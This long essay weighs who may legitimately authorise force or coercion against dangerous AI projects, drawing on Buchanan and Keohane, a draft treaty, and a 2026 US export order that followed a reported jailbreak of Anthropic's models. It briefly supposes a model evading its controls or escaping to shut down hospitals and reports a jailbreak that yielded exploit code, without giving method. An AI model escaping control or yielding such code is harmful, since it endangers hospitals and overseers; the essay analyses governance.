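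The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of actors who may act alone. Suppose each of ten governments has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a deadly one, and their errors are independent. If any of them may attack alone, the chance of a mistaken attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If at least six must agree, it is about three in a million. In reality, governments share intelligence and make the same mistakes, as many did over Iraq, so requiring agreement helps less than in this example.

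Requiring agreement also makes it easier to miss a real danger. If five governments each have a veto and each independently has an 80% chance of recognising a deadly project, all five will recognise it only about 33% of the time. Who decides therefore affects whether wrongful attacks or wrongful inaction are more likely.

Authority also affects whether the target has a reason to obey. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that a legitimate institution has the right to rule, which gives others a reason to comply with a rule simply because the institution issued it. A company that thinks its regulator's order is mistaken should normally obey it and appeal. It has no such reason to obey a foreign spy agency, even if the agency is right.

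### The candidates

The host state has the clearest authority over a developer on its territory. Its courts can overturn a bad order and award compensation. But its government answers to its own citizens, who may profit from the project, and people abroad cannot vote it out.

A foreign state can claim self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs" (quoted in O'Meara, *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, 2025), until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The state must report its action to the Council immediately. Buchanan and Keohane point out in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that this requires little, because the state reports on itself and Article 51 sets no criteria for the report and no consequences for an unfavourable one.

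The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII of the Charter without a claim of self-defence. Buchanan and Keohane, following the political scientist Inis Claude, compare its veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it shuts the Council down when the great powers are in sharp conflict, before their dispute can become a war. The veto would block action in the most important AI cases, because the United States and China could each use it to protect their own developers.

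Buchanan and Keohane consider the UN Security Council legitimate but deny that only it may authorise an intervention. They argue that the Council has repeatedly failed to stop atrocities, as in Rwanda, that it obstructs others who would stop them, and that its permanent members are unlikely to give up the veto. They conclude that it is permissible to try to build a better institution, provided that the institution has a reasonable chance of working and the attempt is not too risky. This argument does not allow a single government to bomb a data centre after losing a vote. It also relies on the Council's record with atrocities, and the Council has no comparable record with AI.

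A coalition of democracies is one alternative. Its supporters expect free media and elections to make its decisions more reliable. But elected leaders answer to their own voters and may discount harm to foreigners. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance. Under one proposal, members would also have promised not to use force against each other, which in the case of AI would protect American developers from forcible intervention but not Chinese ones. The resulting resentment could also wreck any agreement between the United States and China to limit AI.

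The remaining candidate is a body created by treaty, such as the Executive Council in MIRI's draft. It gets its authority from the states that join, so its claim over other states is much weaker.

### When the host is "unwilling or unable"

It is difficult for a foreign state to invoke self-defence against a private developer, because the developer's government may not have attacked anyone. Traditionally, a state could use defensive force only against another state that was responsible for the attack or deeply involved in it. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) examines these approaches and a newer doctrine, which allows force against a group on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group.

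In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Deeks imagines a Hezbollah cell in Turkey shooting down an Israeli military jet in international airspace. In her view, Israel may act against the cell on Turkish territory only if Turkey consents or Israel determines that Turkey is unwilling or unable to suppress the threat. The usual reasoning is that force in self-defence must be necessary, and it isn't if the host state can and will stop the attackers.

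Opponents of the doctrine say it has no place in existing international law, according to *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022). One objection concerns due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from harming other states. A breach of that duty normally entitles the victim state to complain or seek compensation. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, quoted in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, thinks the doctrine "profoundly alters" due diligence, because a host state's failure can now expose its territory to attack. The victim also decides for itself whether the host has failed.

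The term "non-state actor" does not exclude companies. Schmitt and Watts list private companies alongside hacker groups, criminals and terrorists in their survey of the law on cyber operations. The difficulty is that a company training a model has not carried out an armed attack, whereas in Deeks's example an aircraft has been shot down.

"Unwilling" is also harder to define in the AI case. Turkey would know that shooting down aircraft is wrong and would have to decide whether to stop it. But a host state that has inspected an AI project and judged it safe disagrees with the foreign government about the facts. If that disagreement counted as unwillingness, the doctrine would let the more frightened government overrule the other.

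The doctrine fits better if an AI system has already escaped and is shutting down hospitals in a neighbouring country. If people are dying and the host country cannot switch the system off, the neighbour can reasonably argue that this amounts to an armed attack, even though the developer did not intend it. Even then, the doctrine would allow only the force needed to stop that system, and would not extend to the developer's other projects.

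Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) see the "unwilling or unable" model as a useful basis for collective countermeasures short of force, in which several states help the victim of a cyber operation. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that a state takes in response to another state's breach of international law. Agreed criteria would help small states that cannot defend their own networks. Countermeasures suit AI better than a right to bomb, because a mistake does less damage. But the host state must first have broken a legal duty, and it is doubtful that permitting a training run many experts consider safe would count as a breach.

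### The accountability scheme of 2004

Buchanan and Keohane designed their 2004 scheme for military action against threats that are not yet imminent. They thought it too dangerous to let each state decide alone, and also too dangerous to let a veto block every preventive action. Their solution was to make both sides answer for what they said:

1. The state that wants to act presents its evidence to the Security Council. Others can question it, and they also discuss non-military options.
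2. It signs a contract with a diverse group of states, in which it accepts a later review and any penalties.
3. After the action, an impartial body gets free access to the target country. It assesses the effects, whether the earlier claims were credible, and whether the force was proportionate.
4. If the review finds against the intervener, the intervener faces sanctions. If it finds that the action was justified, the states that opposed it face them instead.
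5. If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which holds its own hearing and review.

The contract is supposed to discourage exaggeration, because a government that knows inspectors will check its claims has a reason to be careful. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. An intervener found to be in the wrong would also lose much of its control over any territory it occupied. If the intervener was right, countries that had stayed out might have to help pay for reconstruction.

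A permanent member could try to veto a finding against itself. To prevent this, the Council would agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural. Procedural votes pass with the support of nine of the fifteen members and cannot be vetoed.

Critics doubt that this would be enough. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, cites the argument that reviewers could not bind powerful states without the backing of something close to a world government. Buchanan replies that powerful states need credibility and allies, which gives them a reason to accept limits, while weaker states would join to restrain the powerful ones. That is plausible for a state that needs other countries' bases or money, but less convincing for one that can secretly sabotage a data centre from its own territory.

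### A contested training run

In the earlier example, experts gave the disputed training run an average 3.7% chance of killing everyone. Suppose a foreign government tells the Security Council that the run is larger than the company admits, that the company has hidden tests in which an earlier model evaded its controls, and that the finished system would pose an unacceptable risk of extinction. The government deposits $10 billion. An ally of the host state vetoes the action, but the coalition of democracies approves it after the host refuses an inspection. The attack destroys the data centre and kills 30 people.

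The reviewers can check the first two claims against electricity bills, chip purchases and test records. They can also judge whether a raid would have killed fewer people. But while inspectors in Iraq could look for weapons that either existed or did not, these reviewers must assess the danger of a system that was never finished. They cannot establish conclusively what it would have done unless someone finishes building it.

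Suppose the records look suspicious, and reviewers would find similar records in 90% of deadly projects but also in 60% of harmless ones, because large training runs have much in common. Someone who started from the experts' average estimate should then raise their probability that the project is deadly to only about 5.4%. After a full investigation, both governments could still believe they had been right.

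The scheme's penalties depend on finding out who was wrong, which is difficult in every possible outcome:

| | The project was deadly | The project was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention goes ahead | No catastrophe, and no proof that one was coming | No catastrophe, and no proof that none was coming |
| Opponents block it | Extinction, and nobody left to penalise them | No catastrophe, and the opponents appear to have been right |

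Penalties for those who wrongly oppose an intervention do nothing if the feared harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to impose them. They could still work for a smaller disaster that left the institutions standing. Penalties for those who intervene are also unreliable, since a government that put the risk at 10% is not proved wrong when the project turns out to have been harmless. With hundreds of similar forecasts, reviewers could check whether about a tenth came true, but there will not be hundreds of attacks on AI projects.

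The scheme works better if the reviewers judge what the intervener claimed to know. A government that invented the hidden tests should lose its deposit whether or not the project was dangerous. One that reported its evidence honestly and disclosed the experts' disagreement should not lose it merely because the danger remains unproven. This rule would deter lying, but a government that reported every fact correctly and overestimated the danger would still keep its deposit. That is a good reason to have other states assess the evidence before the attack.

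The contract could also require the intervener to preserve evidence. If the intervener disabled the chips instead of bombing them, independent researchers could examine the half-trained model. They still could not prove what the finished model would have done, but they would learn more than if the chips had been destroyed.

### Is the target liable, and what happens afterwards?

Steven Lee objects in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) that careful procedures do not justify attacking someone who has not attacked yet. A defender may normally use force because the aggressor has become liable to it, having lost its usual right not to be attacked. Lee argues that any justification for preventive force must explain how a state becomes liable for aggression that is only expected, and that Buchanan and Keohane fail to explain this.

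Buchanan has since answered that the target can already be doing wrong by imposing a dire risk on others. The 2004 article also cites the criminal law of conspiracy, under which people can be guilty before they carry out their plan. The comparison does not suit most developers, who do not intend a catastrophe the way conspirators intend a crime. The argument about risk is stronger, since a reckless developer, like the drunk driver in Vergara's comparison, can endanger people without meaning to hurt anyone. But that argument makes only those responsible for the project liable. Harm to the cleaners and the neighbours, who have done nothing wrong, needs a separate justification.

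Banta's objection is about what happens after the war. In their reply to critics, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane said that the institutions they proposed should help ensure that force is proportionate, given the possible consequences of overthrowing a government. Banta tests this by imagining that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had met their conditions. In this scenario, Iraq really has weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists, a coalition of democracies approves the invasion, and the United States accepts a later review.

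He concludes that the occupation would still have gone badly. Research on rebuilding states suggests that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, which for Iraq's 25 million people means over 500,000. The United States never had 200,000 there. Announcing a force of half a million beforehand would have looked like a plan for conquest, and a small force could not stop the looting that followed the collapse of the state. A review would also not have prevented blunders such as disbanding the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work. Researchers have estimated about half a million Iraqi deaths, mostly from the war's aftermath.

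Banta argues that waiting would probably have led to fewer deaths, even in the worst case, where terrorists used Iraqi weapons against the United States and a defensive war followed. That comparison is speculative, since the number of deaths would depend on the weapon. His criticism of the review is stronger, because an intervener whose claims about weapons proved correct would pass the main check and still control most of what happened next.

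Buchanan's general answer to such critics is that they assume today's incentives, which the new institutions would change. The prospect of a bad review might make a government plan its occupation more carefully, but it would not give the government the soldiers it lacks.

Banta's objection has less force against a single strike on a data centre, which need not involve overthrowing a government. It has more force if the intervener wants the project to stay closed, because stopping a hostile government from restarting it in secret might require the kind of occupation Banta describes.

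Banta accepts that a "near-apocalyptic" threat might justify preventive war even after allowing for uncertainty, but he wants this treated as a temporary exception, with no permanent institution to license it. Extinction from ASI would clearly be such a threat if the evidence were strong enough. However, almost anyone intervening against an ASI project would claim the exception, and without a permanent institution, nobody would be in place to examine the claim.

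### Permission given in advance

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane set aside the democratic coalition, mainly because it would provoke hostility. They propose instead that a fragile democracy sign a contract allowing named states, its guarantors, to intervene if someone overthrows its elected government by force. The contract could also cover massive human rights violations that the government can no longer stop.

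The contract would be between the guarantors and the country's people, with the elected government acting as the people's agent. Only democratic governments could sign, so that dictators could not use guarantors to suppress a revolt. A vague complaint such as "creeping authoritarianism" would not trigger intervention. A legitimate government, but not the leaders of a coup, could cancel the contract at any time. The Security Council could void it by a procedural vote of nine members. The guarantors would have to accept hearings beforehand and a review afterwards, as in the 2004 scheme.

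A state might sign in order to deter a coup, or to choose its own interveners before a hostile neighbour invades on a humanitarian pretext. A country that hosts AI data centres could have similar reasons. It might fear that criminals or rebels would seize a powerful model, or that a foreign power would bomb a site it could have switched off. An AI version of the contract would need at least the following:

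- **Triggers that outsiders can observe.** Examples are a training run above an agreed limit that the host has failed to stop within 48 hours, or a model that has escaped its developer's control.
- **Permitted measures.** The host might allow guarantors to cut the power or disable chips, but not to use missiles.
- **Named guarantors.** None of them should own a competing AI company that would benefit from a shutdown.
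- **Review and compensation.** An impartial body would inspect the site, and the guarantors would pay for damage caused by a false alarm.

Cancellation is harder to arrange. If the host can withdraw at any time, it can do so the day before it starts a prohibited training run. A notice period would prevent this, but Buchanan and Keohane think most states would regard a contract they could not revoke at will as a violation of sovereignty. A compromise would allow withdrawal at any time but require the chips to be switched off first.

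The main limitation of such a contract is that a government determined to build ASI would not sign it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that other states could make signing a condition of recognising a new state or admitting it to trade agreements or alliances. Countries that export advanced chips could also require buyers to sign. This would reach states that do not yet have large data centres, though a poor country that had to sign to get any chips would not have agreed very freely.

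The proposal is least useful in the most dangerous cases. China could not sign because only democracies may take part, and it is hard to imagine the United States allowing foreign guarantors to disable its data centres. A guarantor might also break its promise to intervene, as Buchanan and Keohane admit, and it would have strong reason to if the host had nuclear weapons.

### An Executive Council of two

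In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, the two countries that the precommitment model cannot reach. The Council appoints the head of the treaty's technical body, sets the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. Other countries can join if the existing members agree, and the Council can invite selected countries to discussions without giving them a vote.

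Any member may take a Protective Action without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. In the example of ten governments, this arrangement would let any one of them act on its own mistaken judgement.

One argument for the Council is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so no agreement can work without both governments, and only they could stop those developers without a war. Another is speed, since a body of two can meet within hours and the head of the technical body can change the limits on training immediately in an emergency, although the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The rivalry between the two countries also provides some protection against false accusations, because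 neither is likely to help the other invent evidence against companies in its own country.

But about four fifths of humanity live outside the United States and China. The Council can amend the treaty by agreement between its members, so a country could join under one set of limits and later be bound by stricter ones that it never accepted. Treaty members outside the Council may recommend amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the Council does not have to follow their advice. Rivalry between the United States and China does not protect other countries either, because both powers might like to keep those countries dependent on them for AI, and each might overlook the other's attacks in return for the same favour.

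The review of Protective Actions is the weakest part of the draft. Suppose the United States bombs a data centre in Brazil, and Brazil complains that the evidence was false. The Council's decisions require consensus between its two members, the United States and China, and the draft does not make a member step aside when its own conduct is under review. Either member could therefore block a finding against itself, but the two could condemn France for the same attack.

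Even a finding against the attacker might not help Brazil. The draft's listed remedies include sanctions, more monitoring and giving up AI chips, but not compensation.

Buchanan and Keohane call their criteria for legitimate global institutions the Complex Standard. Under this standard, an institution need not be perfectly just, and its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more criteria it meets. The table gives Buchanan and Keohane's judgement of the Security Council and applies the main criteria to the Executive Council.

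| Criterion | Security Council | MIRI's Executive Council |
|---|---|---|
| Respects basic human rights | Generally yes | Depends on how members carry out Protective Actions |
| Does what it claims to do | Mixed, with failures in Bosnia, Rwanda and Darfur | Doubtful if a member breaks the limits itself |
| Achieves more than states would without it | Yes, partly through peacekeeping | Potentially a great deal, if both powers stop |
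| Transparency | Poor, since key negotiations are secret | Limited, since it need not publish its reviews |
| Accountability | Poor, with no court to review its decisions | Poor, since members can block findings against themselves |
| Can revise its goals and rules | Fairly good, except for the veto | Very good for its members, poor for everyone else |

By this standard, the Executive Council would have a good claim to restrain American and Chinese developers. Both governments would have agreed to its rules, and nobody else could do the job. Its claim to judge attacks on other countries is much weaker, because those countries would suffer from its mistakes and have no power to correct them.

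The voting rule would be fairly easy to improve. A member under review could lose its vote, and a panel from countries outside the dispute could decide the facts. The 2004 scheme's deposit would provide money for compensation. Scher and colleagues could object that the great powers would refuse to join on these terms, and they may be right. But a country asked to accept foreign strikes on its territory can also refuse, and the treaty needs nearly every country to join.

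A more modest change might be acceptable to both groups. Buchanan and Keohane's *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* sketches an informal system for drone strikes in which states set out their procedures beforehand and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards. An ombudsperson would have broad authority to investigate and publicise abuses. An ombudsperson for Protective Actions could announce that the evidence against Brazil was false, even if the United States blocked the Council from saying so. She could not make the United States pay for the damage, but other governments could use her findings when judging its intelligence in future.

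## How government powers and orders of 2026 fare against the tests

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest and most powerful AI models, and by the end of the evening nobody could use them. This was the first use of export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). The government acted on its own territory and without force, so the order should be much easier to justify than a strike on a foreign data centre.

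### What the order did

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems.

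On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had jailbroken the model, getting it to give them restricted information about cyberattacks. The order came the next day at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

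The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer whose script tried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had previously used such letters mainly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The public could not read this one until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

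On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Most users regained access on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned. The controls lasted 18 days, the figure given in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, puts the duration at about three weeks.

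In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing these and future models, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also added a filter against the technique described in Amazon's report. It says the filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

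### Two accounts of the danger

The government has said little in public about its evidence. Most of the available detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back. The government's side in the table comes from officials' remarks in Nolan's report and in the legal analysis *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
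| What the jailbreak allowed | The "operability of a cyber weapon", in the words of White House adviser David Sacks | Finding a number of software flaws, and code to exploit one of them |
| Whether other models posed the same risk | No, because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code |
| What happened before the order | Officials spent hours asking for cooperation, and the company refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | The company had 90 minutes to withdraw it and no earlier warning of a security threat, according to an unnamed source |

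The claims about other models are less contradictory than they look, because Anthropic judged the danger by what this jailbreak had unlocked, while the government judged it by what the model could do if its safeguards failed more widely. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It also thinks someone will probably find a jailbreak eventually that unlocks a wide range of these abilities.

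The government's strongest argument starts from those admissions. Amazon found a way past the safeguards within two days of the release, and a hostile intelligence service might find a broader one and keep it secret. It could then break into hospitals or power companies before anyone noticed, and nobody could undo the theft or damage. Justifying a temporary halt while inspectors test the safeguards also requires much weaker evidence than justifying an attack would.

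Anthropic replies that no company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop almost every new release. This objection is strong against a rule for the whole industry but weaker against one that covers only the most capable model. But nobody has published evidence that the jailbreak hurt anyone, or that the risk came near the threshold that California's SB 53 sets for a catastrophe.

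The most serious allegation, and the hardest to check, is that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The news outlet Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected this. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it. The order easily passes the harm test if the suspicion was well founded, but if it was a guess, the case for the order depends on the harm a wider jailbreak might have done.

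In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the company's account is no substitute for the center's own findings.

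### Whether the order reduced the danger

The disappearance of Fable 5 hindered only attackers who could not do the same damage with another company's model. If the government was right that no other model on the market was as capable, an attacker close to a wider jailbreak lost a great deal. Assessing the order's benefit therefore requires the same unpublished evidence as assessing the harm.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of chips with serial numbers. This is a good argument about software that people can copy, but Fable 5's users never had a copy of the model, and Anthropic switched it off in an evening. The argument is stronger against the order's wording, which required Anthropic to sort its users by a fact it could not check.

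The order also stopped the trusted organisations from using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, while attackers with other tools could keep looking for them. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the order in an open letter, described in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. No public estimate compares the loss to defenders with the protection the order gave.

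The way the order ended raises a further doubt. One more filter aimed at one technique would not have fixed a general weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and a narrow weakness would not have required shutting down both models. The government could fairly answer that it did not know which kind of weakness it faced, and that the pause gave it time to test the safeguards. That answer works for Fable 5 but is less convincing for Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to use the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly exposed.

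### Notice and narrower measures

Both sides agree that Anthropic did not do what the government asked, but they disagree about how long the company had to respond and how much it knew. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration therefore reluctantly imposed the controls. Amodei reportedly told officials that the jailbreak was narrow. On the day of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

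Even in an emergency, the government could have shared Amazon's report with Anthropic. About a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter, which was enough time to send the report and let Anthropic try to reproduce the result overnight. If Anthropic had still refused to act, the claim that coercion was a last resort would be much stronger.

Narrower orders were available too. Commerce could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, or suspended only the kinds of coding request it used. It could also have limited the order to users from hostile countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that one regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. A Chinese agency might have evaded such a limit by posing as a company elsewhere, so Commerce had some reason to go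 further. It is harder to see why Anthropic's own foreign staff had to lose access. Rozenshtein points out that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The damage was fairly limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available and the suspension was short. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. A hospital can usually switch to an older model, but it needs more than five hours on a Friday to do so safely.

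### Doubts about the purpose

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in court with the Defense Department over a contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection.

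A government that mainly wants to prevent harm should treat equally dangerous models alike. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but the government says the company had already refused a request. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, which suggests that it was not trying to ruin Anthropic.

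The terms of the release are less reassuring, because they give the government influence over Anthropic's future models in exchange for ending an order about one jailbreak. Officials could want that influence for security reasons, since a later model may be more dangerous, but they could also use it to make the company cooperate on other matters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the nature of the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models faced similar restrictions. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for much the same in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

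### Users at home and abroad

Nobody asked Fable 5's users to consent to losing it, but they had no right to veto the order. If the model was dangerous, the danger fell mostly on other people, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker might shut down. Those people's consent matters more than the users', and many of them lived outside the United States.

The order named foreigners as the people to exclude, but unlike Americans, they could not even complain to a representative or vote against the government. When Lutnick partly reopened access on 26 June, he began with organisations in the United States, while foreign partners in the same cybersecurity programme had to wait.

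Politicians abroad reacted angrily. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call" about relying on other countries' technology, and Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, also saw it as a lesson about sovereignty. They objected that a foreign government could switch off something their countries had come to depend on. Someone could object to that and still want protection against cyberattacks, so their statements are poor evidence that Europeans would have rejected the order's stated aim.

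The United States could have consulted at least one ally quickly. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so the British government had experts who knew the system and could have given an opinion within hours. Their agreement would have been a useful check on the American evidence, though it would not have amounted to consent by the British public.

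### Authority and review

As the host state, the United States has the clearest authority to restrain Anthropic. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this order did not meet those standards.

The legal dispute is about whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work). The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model.

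Commerce could reply that access lets the technology leak out, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable 5's answers. The essay counters that an expert can also, with much effort, reconstruct something like an ordinary program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

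Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. That would support blocking particular answers, but to justify barring foreigners from the whole model, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which is the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it thought existing law did not clearly cover such access.

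Review was the weakest part of the process. Kessler said that Commerce did not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The export control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. Under such a procedure, a government that turns out to have been wrong pays no compensation and may never have to explain its decision.

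Kessler's testimony also suggested that the order would have a lasting effect. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. When asked how the government would get companies to take part, Kessler said companies now knew that the government had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not. A voluntary system backed by that threat is coercive in the extortion sense, and companies cannot know in advance what would lead the government to carry it out.

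### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The earlier dispute began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for the Pentagon.

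Here the government objected that the developer restricted its product too much; it was not trying to stop the developer from endangering the public. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the department's reasons. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

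That is a serious concern, but the danger comes from the military's reliance on Claude, so the military can avoid it by using something else. A customer that stops buying a product does not coerce the seller. The designation went further because it also restricted what other companies could buy for their defence work. It came after Anthropic had refused a contract term, and it penalised the company for keeping two safeguards.

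Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August a federal court in California found one of them "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The court held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

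Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and held that courts should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour where national security is at stake. The dissenting judge thought that the Washington statute, like the one in the California case, required malicious intent.

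But Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the courts also disagreed about the motive, although both had the same facts and record. The Washington majority found that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. If judges with the full record cannot agree on a government's purpose, outsiders have little chance of determining the purpose of the June order from a short letter and a few posts by officials.

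The Washington appeals court accepted that no less restrictive measure was available. It also held that the department's failure to follow a required procedure before the exclusion was a harmless error. That may be sound law, but skipping the procedure makes the designation harder to defend morally, because the procedure exists so that a company can answer the claims against it before it loses business. The court ruled nearly seven months after the exclusion. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and the restriction the court upheld remained in force in November.

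### The EU's powers

In the European Union a provider can read beforehand what the regulator may do to it. The AI Act's enforcement provisions for general-purpose models move from mild measures to severe ones:

1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the European Commission can require documents and explanations from the provider.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.
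3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold talks with the provider, and can make the provider's own promises binding instead.
4. **Fines.** Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, withholds information or access, or ignores a corrective measure. For a large developer, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover.

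The provider has procedural rights at the later steps. Article 94 applies those in EU product safety law, which requires the authority to give its exact reasons and allow at least ten working days for a reply, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

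With ten working days to answer the June letter, Anthropic would have had until 26 June, the day Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The EU's procedure is fairer, but it delays action. If hackers had really been using the jailbreak, ten working days would have been far too long, and the Commission would have had to invoke the exception for urgent cases. An official could misuse that exception to avoid a hearing, although a court could examine the decision later.

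Article 93 of the Act requires "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before the Commission can demand measures to reduce it. It does not repeat that condition for withdrawal or recall, the most severe measures, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general requirement of proportionality partly makes up for the missing condition, but a provider still cannot tell exactly how dangerous a model must be before the Commission may remove it.

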